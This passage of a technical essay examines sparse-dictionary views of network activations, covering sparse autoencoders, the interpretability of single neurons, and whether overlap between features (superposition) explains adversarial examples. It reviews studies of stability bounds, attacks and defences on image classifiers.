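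Dorrell's result is more troubling for the InceptionV1 findings, because it concerns perfectly trained SAEs. In an optimal dictionary, no atom is active *only* when another atom is. Gorton's SAE split a boundary neuron into one atom for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur on one side. If the general atom fired at every boundary, the fur atom would never be active without it, and Dorrell's condition rules that out. An optimal dictionary has to separate furry boundaries from the rest in some other way, even if the network represents fur as an addition to a general boundary.

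Dorrell also shows that as a dictionary gets wider, the best solution divides the data more and more finely until every direction that occurs has its own atom. Curves come in a continuous range of orientations, so we could expect an SAE with eight times as many atoms as channels to add atoms for orientations between those of the curve neurons, even if the network represents those orientations only through weak responses from two neighbouring neurons.

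A sparse fit with recognisable atoms is not enough to show that a network uses those atoms, though this does not mean that the atoms are arbitrary. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but that scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. Similarly, random filters rebuilt a layer's input in VGG-16 slightly better than learned ones. To show that a network uses an atom, one has to change the activations along that direction and see whether the output changes as expected from the atom's meaning.

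*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) complicates even that test. It presents a single direction that steers language models towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it is added, whereas in a dictionary a larger coefficient is supposed to mean more of the same feature.

### Overlapping atoms again

An SAE's encoder takes a single thresholding step, so it has the same trouble separating overlapping atoms as the convolutional layer it is meant to explain. In the two-channel example, fur of strength 2 has inner products of 2 with the fur atom, 1.75 with the curve atom and 1.08 with the wheel atom. If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, the threshold must be at least 1.75 to set the curve's coefficient to zero, which reduces the fur's coefficient from 2 to at most 0.25. Trained weights can do better, but the encoder is still limited to one linear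 map and a threshold.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that subtracts each chosen atom's contribution before it looks for the next. On the example it picks fur with a coefficient of 2, the remainder is zero, and the curve never becomes active. (It can't repair the case of fur plus a wheel, where the wrong answer really is the sparsest.)

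Costa and colleagues compared the matching-pursuit SAE with four ordinary kinds of SAE on MNIST digits. With ten atoms per digit, the ordinary SAEs stopped improving as the dictionary grew, while the matching-pursuit SAE kept improving. Its atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the atoms it selected for any one digit overlapped less. They conclude that one-step encoders implicitly push the dictionary towards nearly orthogonal atoms.

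If so, an ordinary SAE would miss or distort features that overlap strongly. Features for neighbouring curve orientations are obvious candidates, since a slightly rotated curve should produce similar activations. However, the experiment used pixels of handwritten digits, and nobody knows the true atoms of handwriting, so it shows a better fit but not better identification of the atoms.

### The case for single neurons

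Activation dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and the median neuron in the small language model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, much of which came from InceptionV1.

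Cammarata and Chris Olah found the best-known example in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next, apparently stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing downstream reads that combination back out, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

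The most relevant experiment for convolutional networks is a retraining of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes of the sort that help deep layers learn. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. This last result is a good test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated features with the same neuron. The small networks instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

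The essay is, by its own description, an informal working hypothesis, and *Media Monitor* mentions researchers who were unconvinced, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who thought it little more than a hunch. "Easy to interpret" is a judgement, and a V shape that unifies cats and cars for one reader may look like an excuse to another. The retrained networks show that a convolutional classifier can do without tangled neurons, which is a strong result if it holds up, but they are different networks from the original InceptionV1, which still has a messy last layer. Cammarata attributes this to a learning failure in which neurons grow into neighbouring territory, rather than to superposition.

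Cammarata and Gorton could both be right about the curve detectors. When a curve's orientation falls between the orientations that two neurons detect best, both respond weakly. One can describe those activations as two neurons, each with a plain meaning, or as one atom that combines them. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next layer. If the combination is itself a feature, some of that layer's filters should respond to it specifically and not just to the two neurons separately.

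### Results from language models

The rest of the recent evidence for neurons comes from transformers. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. ReLU channels have no negative pole, so these figures have no exact counterpart in a network like VGG-16.

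In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its contribution is the same each time. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

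That method relies on how transformers are built. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running sum that passes through the whole network (the residual stream). In a language model, one can translate such a vector into words. A channel inside a block of a residual convolutional network does something similar, adding a fixed pattern of weights over a few positions. InceptionV1 and VGG-16 have no running sum, so a channel's contribution goes straight into the next layer's filters, where there is no vocabulary to translate it. One can still judge channels by their effects, but the 1 per cent figure doesn't apply to them.

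The difference in structure may also affect where superposition occurs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. By analogy, superposition would be more likely in the sums between the blocks of a ResNet than in the ReLU channels of VGG-16, but this is a guess because her argument concerns transformers.

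Interpretable neurons would not be enough to show that the layers act as sparse dictionaries. If the atoms of the activations are single channels, the dictionary is the identity matrix, and the code z is as dense as the activations. In the early layers of VGG-16, half to two thirds of its entries are then non-zero. The code would count as sparse only if most of the non-zero values were too small to matter.

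Researchers have tested this in language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. It also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found less sparsity elsewhere. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment.

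*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of atom directly and found transformer neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. The same comparison could be run on InceptionV1 or VGG-16. One version would set all but the k largest channels at each position to zero, and the other would rebuild the activations from k SAE atoms. The test would measure how much classification accuracy each version loses. If the SAE needed far fewer non-zeros for the same accuracy, directions across channels would be the better candidates for atoms. If it needed about as many, its dictionary would add little to what the channels already show.

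## What the sparse view explains about adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Shifting each pixel in a photograph of a truck by a few grey levels can make the network label it a car, even though a person still sees a truck.

Overlap between atoms may explain adversarial examples, because a unit that responds to its own atom also responds a little to every atom that overlaps with it. This argument applies to both a layer's filters and feature directions across channels.

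### How small pushes add up

Suppose a unit detects a target atom, and 100 other atoms each have an inner product of 0.1 with the target. An attacker adds each of the 100 to the signal with a coefficient of 0.05. Each one raises the unit's response by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so together they raise it by 0.5. If the unit's threshold is 0.3, it outputs 0.2, although the attacker never added the target.

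The same threshold works well on ordinary inputs. If two of the 100 atoms are present with a coefficient of 1, they raise the response by 0.2, and the unit stays off. If all 100 are present with coefficients of 0.05 and random signs, most of their contributions cancel, typically leaving about 0.05. An attacker gets ten times as much from the same atoms by choosing the signs so that all the contributions add.

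How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how the changes are limited. If no coefficient may change by more than 0.05, changing the target alone raises its response by 0.05, while changing all 101 atoms raises it by 0.55. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole list of changes, spreading them out helps much less. The small changes to the other 100 atoms have a combined length of 0.5 and raise the response by 0.5, the same as a single change of 0.5 to the target. The best mixture of the two with that length raises it by 0.71, so the overlap makes the attack only 41 per cent stronger.

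### Stability bounds for sparse signals

*Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) calculates how large an attack a classifier can withstand if its inputs fit the sparse model. The paper assumes that a signal has a sparse code Γ over a known dictionary, and that its label is the sign of wᵀΓ + ω, where w is a weight vector and ω a constant. The margin O is the smallest absolute value of this score on any clean signal. The attacker may add any perturbation of length up to ε.

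Suppose first that an ideal solver looks for the locally sparsest code that rebuilds the attacked signal to within ε. If neither this code nor the true one has more than k non-zeros in any stripe, the earlier stability bound limits the distance between them to

2ε / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

The score can change by at most ‖w‖ times this distance, so the label stays correct if

ε < (O / 2‖w‖) · √(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

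With O/‖w‖ = 1 and a coherence of 0.01, the classifier can withstand attacks of length up to 0.48 if the number of non-zeros, k, is 5, 0.36 if k is 25, and 0.05 if k is 50. With a coherence of 0.1, the limit is 0.16 if k is 5, and there is no guarantee if k is 6. The solver doesn't have to find the right atoms, as long as its errors are too small to change the sign of the score.

With more than two classes, the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors replaces ‖w‖. Adding a class can increase this distance but never reduce it, which fits the observation that networks with many classes are easier to fool.

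Like the earlier guarantees, these don't cover VGG-16, whose measured coherence and density make the number under the square root negative.

### Thresholding and basis pursuit under attack

Romano and colleagues also derived bounds for the forward pass and for layered basis pursuit. In both, the possible error grows with depth. For a single layer and a code with k non-zeros in total, the bounds are

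thresholding: ε < O/(√k‖w‖) − (k − 1)μ|Γmax| − β

basis pursuit: ε < O/(7.5k‖w‖), provided that k ≤ ⅓(1 + 1/μ).

Coherence directly lowers the bound for thresholding and also requires a higher threshold β. For basis pursuit, it only limits how many non-zeros the code may have.

The bounds were tested on artificial signals with four non-zero coefficients of sizes between 1 and 2, a margin of 1 and a weight vector of length 1. With these values, the thresholding bound is 0.25 − 7μ, where μ is the coherence, and the basis pursuit bound is 0.033 for any coherence up to 0.09. Thresholding therefore has the better guarantee when the atoms hardly overlap, but it has no guarantee once the coherence reaches 0.036.

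The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss changes with each input value, then shifts each value by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. With 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, thresholding and basis pursuit were about equally robust. With 150 atoms, basis pursuit was clearly better. By the Welch bound, 150 atoms in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.058, so no dictionary of that size could have given thresholding a guarantee. Both algorithms withstood larger attacks than their bounds guaranteed.

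Romano and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary convolutional network with one whose first three layers ran several iterations of basis pursuit. Both had the same number of weights. The basis pursuit network was more robust on all three datasets.

This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it closely, because each network learned its own filters and, as the paper acknowledges, nothing guarantees that real images have a useful margin. The bigger weakness is the attack, which takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image. Extra iterations make a network more nonlinear, so that gradient may be less accurate a full step away. An attack with many small steps could reduce the difference between the two networks.

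### Training filters to overlap less

All these bounds improve as coherence falls, so it seems natural to penalise overlap between filters in training. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) had already done something similar in *Parseval Networks*, but their aim was to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a small perturbation can grow exponentially with depth.

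For a matrix of filters, the constant is the largest singular value, and a ReLU doesn't increase it. Overlap matters here too. If 100 filters of length one all have inner products of 0.1 with one another, the layer can stretch a perturbation by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 3.3. For orthogonal filters the factor is 1. With the filters as the columns of W, the penalty is

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this fully after every training update would be slow, so Cisse and colleagues take one small step towards the minimum each time.

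Their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, and were more robust than ordinary networks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training, in which the training data include adversarial examples made for the current network, worked better than either method alone.

Romano and colleagues offer their theory as an explanation for this success, but their bounds depend on the largest overlap between atoms, while the penalty reduces the average overlap. For example, the four atoms (0.71, 0), (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71) make the penalty as small as any four atoms in two dimensions can, and they never stretch a perturbation, yet their coherence is 1 because they form two identical pairs. The limit on stretching could therefore account for the improved robustness by itself, whether or not the activations are sparse codes.

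### Raising the sparsity weight at test time

SDNet allows a more direct test because researchers can change the sparsity weight λ of its sparse coding layer after training. In theory, if λ grows in proportion to the noise and the true code is sparse enough, the layer activates no wrong atoms. Increasing λ this way is equivalent to raising the threshold above 0.5 in the interference calculation. Dai and colleagues trained SDNet-18 on clean images with λ = 0.1 and then increased λ for noisy ones.

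This worked well on random noise. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise levels, ResNet-18 classified 44.4 per cent correctly, SDNet with the original λ 50.6 per cent, and SDNet with a larger λ 64.9 per cent. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 22.7, 25.0 and 29.2 per cent. The method chose λ automatically, based on how poorly the layer's code reconstructed its input. On CIFAR-10, the chosen values rose from 0.49 for the weakest noise to 0.94 for the strongest. The method requires knowing the type of noise in advance.

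The adversarial test used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Each pixel value changes by at most 8/255 | Whole change has length at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.01% | 29.47% |
| SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | 0.11% | 29.95% |
| SDNet-18, tuned λ | 35.18% | 62.80% |

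With the original λ, SDNet is not meaningfully more robust than ResNet. Replacing the first convolution with a sparse coding layer gave almost no protection by itself.

The improvement in the last row comes from changing λ, but Dai and colleagues computed the attacks on SDNet with λ = 0.1. An attacker who knew about the defence would use the tuned λ instead. This should be easy, because training SDNet already requires gradients through the sparse coding layer. Accuracy against such an attacker can't be higher than 35.18 per cent, since the attacker could still use the old perturbations, and it could be much lower. The result shows that perturbations made for one value of λ often fail at another, which is useful against an attacker who can't adapt.

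A defence can appear robust because the attack used to test it was faulty. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a defence by Nayebi and Ganguli that used strongly nonlinear activations. Brendel and Bethge found that attacks on it had failed because of numerical problems in computing them. When they stabilised the computation, the attacks succeeded. This defence did not use sparse coding, but robustness figures for any defence depend on the quality of the attack.

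### Superposition in toy models

Features in superposition always overlap. Elhage and co-workers suspected a link between superposition and adversarial examples when they introduced their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this using toy models of the same kind, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity to vary the amount of superposition. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, estimated from the lengths of the feature directions. The attacker could change the input by 10 per cent of its average length to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

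Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features form opposite pairs, like the two features that shared one dimension earlier. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so fewer pushes can add up. This might explain the dip, but Gorton and Lewis leave it as an open question.

In tests of the reverse direction, adversarial training made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In a comparison of one robust and one non-robust model, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust model. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features in the non-robust model but only a few in the robust one.

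The amount of superposition doesn't determine robustness by itself. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than others with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the feature directions are arranged also matters. That would fit the interference calculation, in which the result depends on how many atoms overlap the target and by how much.

An attacker in the toy model can also change each feature separately, whereas someone attacking an image classifier controls only the pixels. There may be no small pixel change that produces the required combination of features.

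### Autoencoder error in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis studied convolutional networks using ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One model had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against perturbations of length up to ε = 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after each of the four stages in each model. With the number of active atoms fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust models.

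They interpret the lower autoencoder error as a sign that robust networks have less superposition. An autoencoder's error is higher when a layer contains more features, has more of them active at once or packs them more densely. They standardised the activations before training the autoencoders, so differences in overall scale don't explain the result. They could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

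An autoencoder's reconstruction error can change without any change in superposition, because it also depends on how many features each image activates. For example, two layers might both give every feature its own channel, so that neither has any superposition, while an average image activates 10 features in one layer and 50 in the other. An autoencoder limited to 32 atoms per image can rebuild the first layer's activations perfectly but not the second's. If adversarial training makes a network ignore faint textures, fewer features will be active per image and the error will fall, whatever happens to the overlap between features.

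Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. After the last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for the one-step attack and 351 for PGD attacks. The increase under PGD is what one would expect if attacks work through interference. In earlier layers, both attacks raised the number by 3 to 40 per cent. But the autoencoders learned from clean activations, and unfamiliar activations might activate extra features for reasons unrelated to interference. Random noise that changes the activations by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

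A different measurement gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted a layer's effective features from how evenly its activity is spread over the autoencoder's atoms. If pᵢ is the share of atom i in the total activation, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four atoms with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. Adversarial training raised F in networks with plenty of capacity and an easy task, and lowered it in networks with a hard task or little capacity. This split appeared in fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower F.

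This weakens the claim that robustness requires less superposition, but F measures superposition no more directly than the autoencoder's error does. F rises whenever a network uses its features more evenly, even if their directions stay the same. Neither study changed superposition in a real network while keeping everything else fixed. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this, so their ResNet18 results can't show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

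### Interference patterns and transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute this to similar overlaps between features in the two networks. They study the final layer, where the features are known, so they don't need sparse autoencoders to find them. In that layer, each class has a weight vector, and the class's score is the inner product of that vector with the activations.

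Their toy network receives evidence for each of several classes, compresses it linearly into fewer dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. If E is the compression matrix, the most efficient change to the input for turning class s into class t is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, the columns of E point in roughly the same directions as the weight vectors, so the change to each class's input depends on how that class overlaps with w_t − w_s. In the earlier example of fur (0.96, 0.28), curve (0.71, 0.71) and wheel (0.28, 0.96), the best attack that turns a curve into fur changes the inputs for fur, curve and wheel in the proportions 0.12, −0.12 and −0.34. The wheel input changes most, even though wheel is neither the original class nor the target.

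PGD attacks closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. However, the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match alone doesn't show that overlap is the cause. Shi and colleagues make the same point.

The control experiments are better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the weight vectors became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted only if it left the correct answer unchanged, so a network that adds up the evidence correctly can't be fooled. With the number of dimensions fixed, robustness fell as the number of classes grew. When one class's direction had to stay orthogonal to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

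To study how adversarial examples transfer between networks, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. They then compared networks trained from different random starts.

| Training data | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| Classes occur independently | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring often occur together | 98% |

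Networks tend to arrange classes that often occur together so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. Independent classes can be arranged in almost any way, so their overlaps differ between networks. The ring allows essentially one arrangement, up to rotation. Rotating all the directions together changes neither their inner products nor the best attack.

The tests on images used mainly vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classifier. For each successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues compared its effect on the scores of all the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between weight vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from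 0.14 to 0.79 by reducing the activations from 29 effective dimensions to 6. They also repeated part of the study on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and again found more overlap between classes when the layer was narrower.

Some of this correlation would appear regardless of what made the networks vulnerable. The last layer is linear, so moving the activations away from "truck" and towards "car" changes every other class's score by that class's overlap with the movement. The correlation is better evidence of what an attack does than of why a small one is enough to fool the network. If overlap were the main cause, networks with narrower layers should also be easier to fool. Shi and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the vision transformers' adversarial robustness was low at every width and changed little.

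### The rival account

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and co-workers proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from the data. Images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A network trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can change them with very small perturbations. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper is a reply to the 2019 title.

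The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains a new network on images with wrong labels. Each image contains an adversarial perturbation towards its wrong label. For example, a picture of a dog is altered so that an earlier network classifies it as a cat, and is then labelled "cat". The new network still classifies many clean images correctly, which suggests that the perturbations contain real information about cats. The sparse view and the paper's own explanation can each account for this result and several others.

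| Observation | Explanation from overlapping features | Explanation from faint predictive patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations look like noise | They push many unrelated features at once | People don't notice the patterns |
| Attacks transfer | Similar data produce similar overlaps | Similar data contain the same patterns |
| Adversarial training costs accuracy | Less overlap leaves room for fewer features | The network gives up useful patterns |
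| Training on wrong labels works | Perturbations contain mixtures of useful features | Perturbations contain the patterns of the wrong label's class |

Both accounts fit these observations, which therefore give little reason to prefer either one. The toy network of Stevinson and colleagues is more informative because its data contain no faint patterns to exploit, and every input is reliable evidence for its class. Attacks still succeed once the classes have to share dimensions, so overlap alone can cause adversarial examples.

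Faint patterns can also make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, even when they don't overlap. Suppose a unit adds up 100 orthogonal features, each with a weight of 0.1 because each is a weak clue to the class. Pushing every feature by 0.05 raises the unit's response by 0.5, just as in the calculation with overlapping atoms. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present their account as an addition to the existing ones. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause.

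In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues favor the more cautious reading. They accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks generally. Even in the strongest control, where attacks disappeared once there were as many dimensions as classes, the network had more capacity as well as less overlap. They leave open whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed size can make it more robust without losing accuracy.
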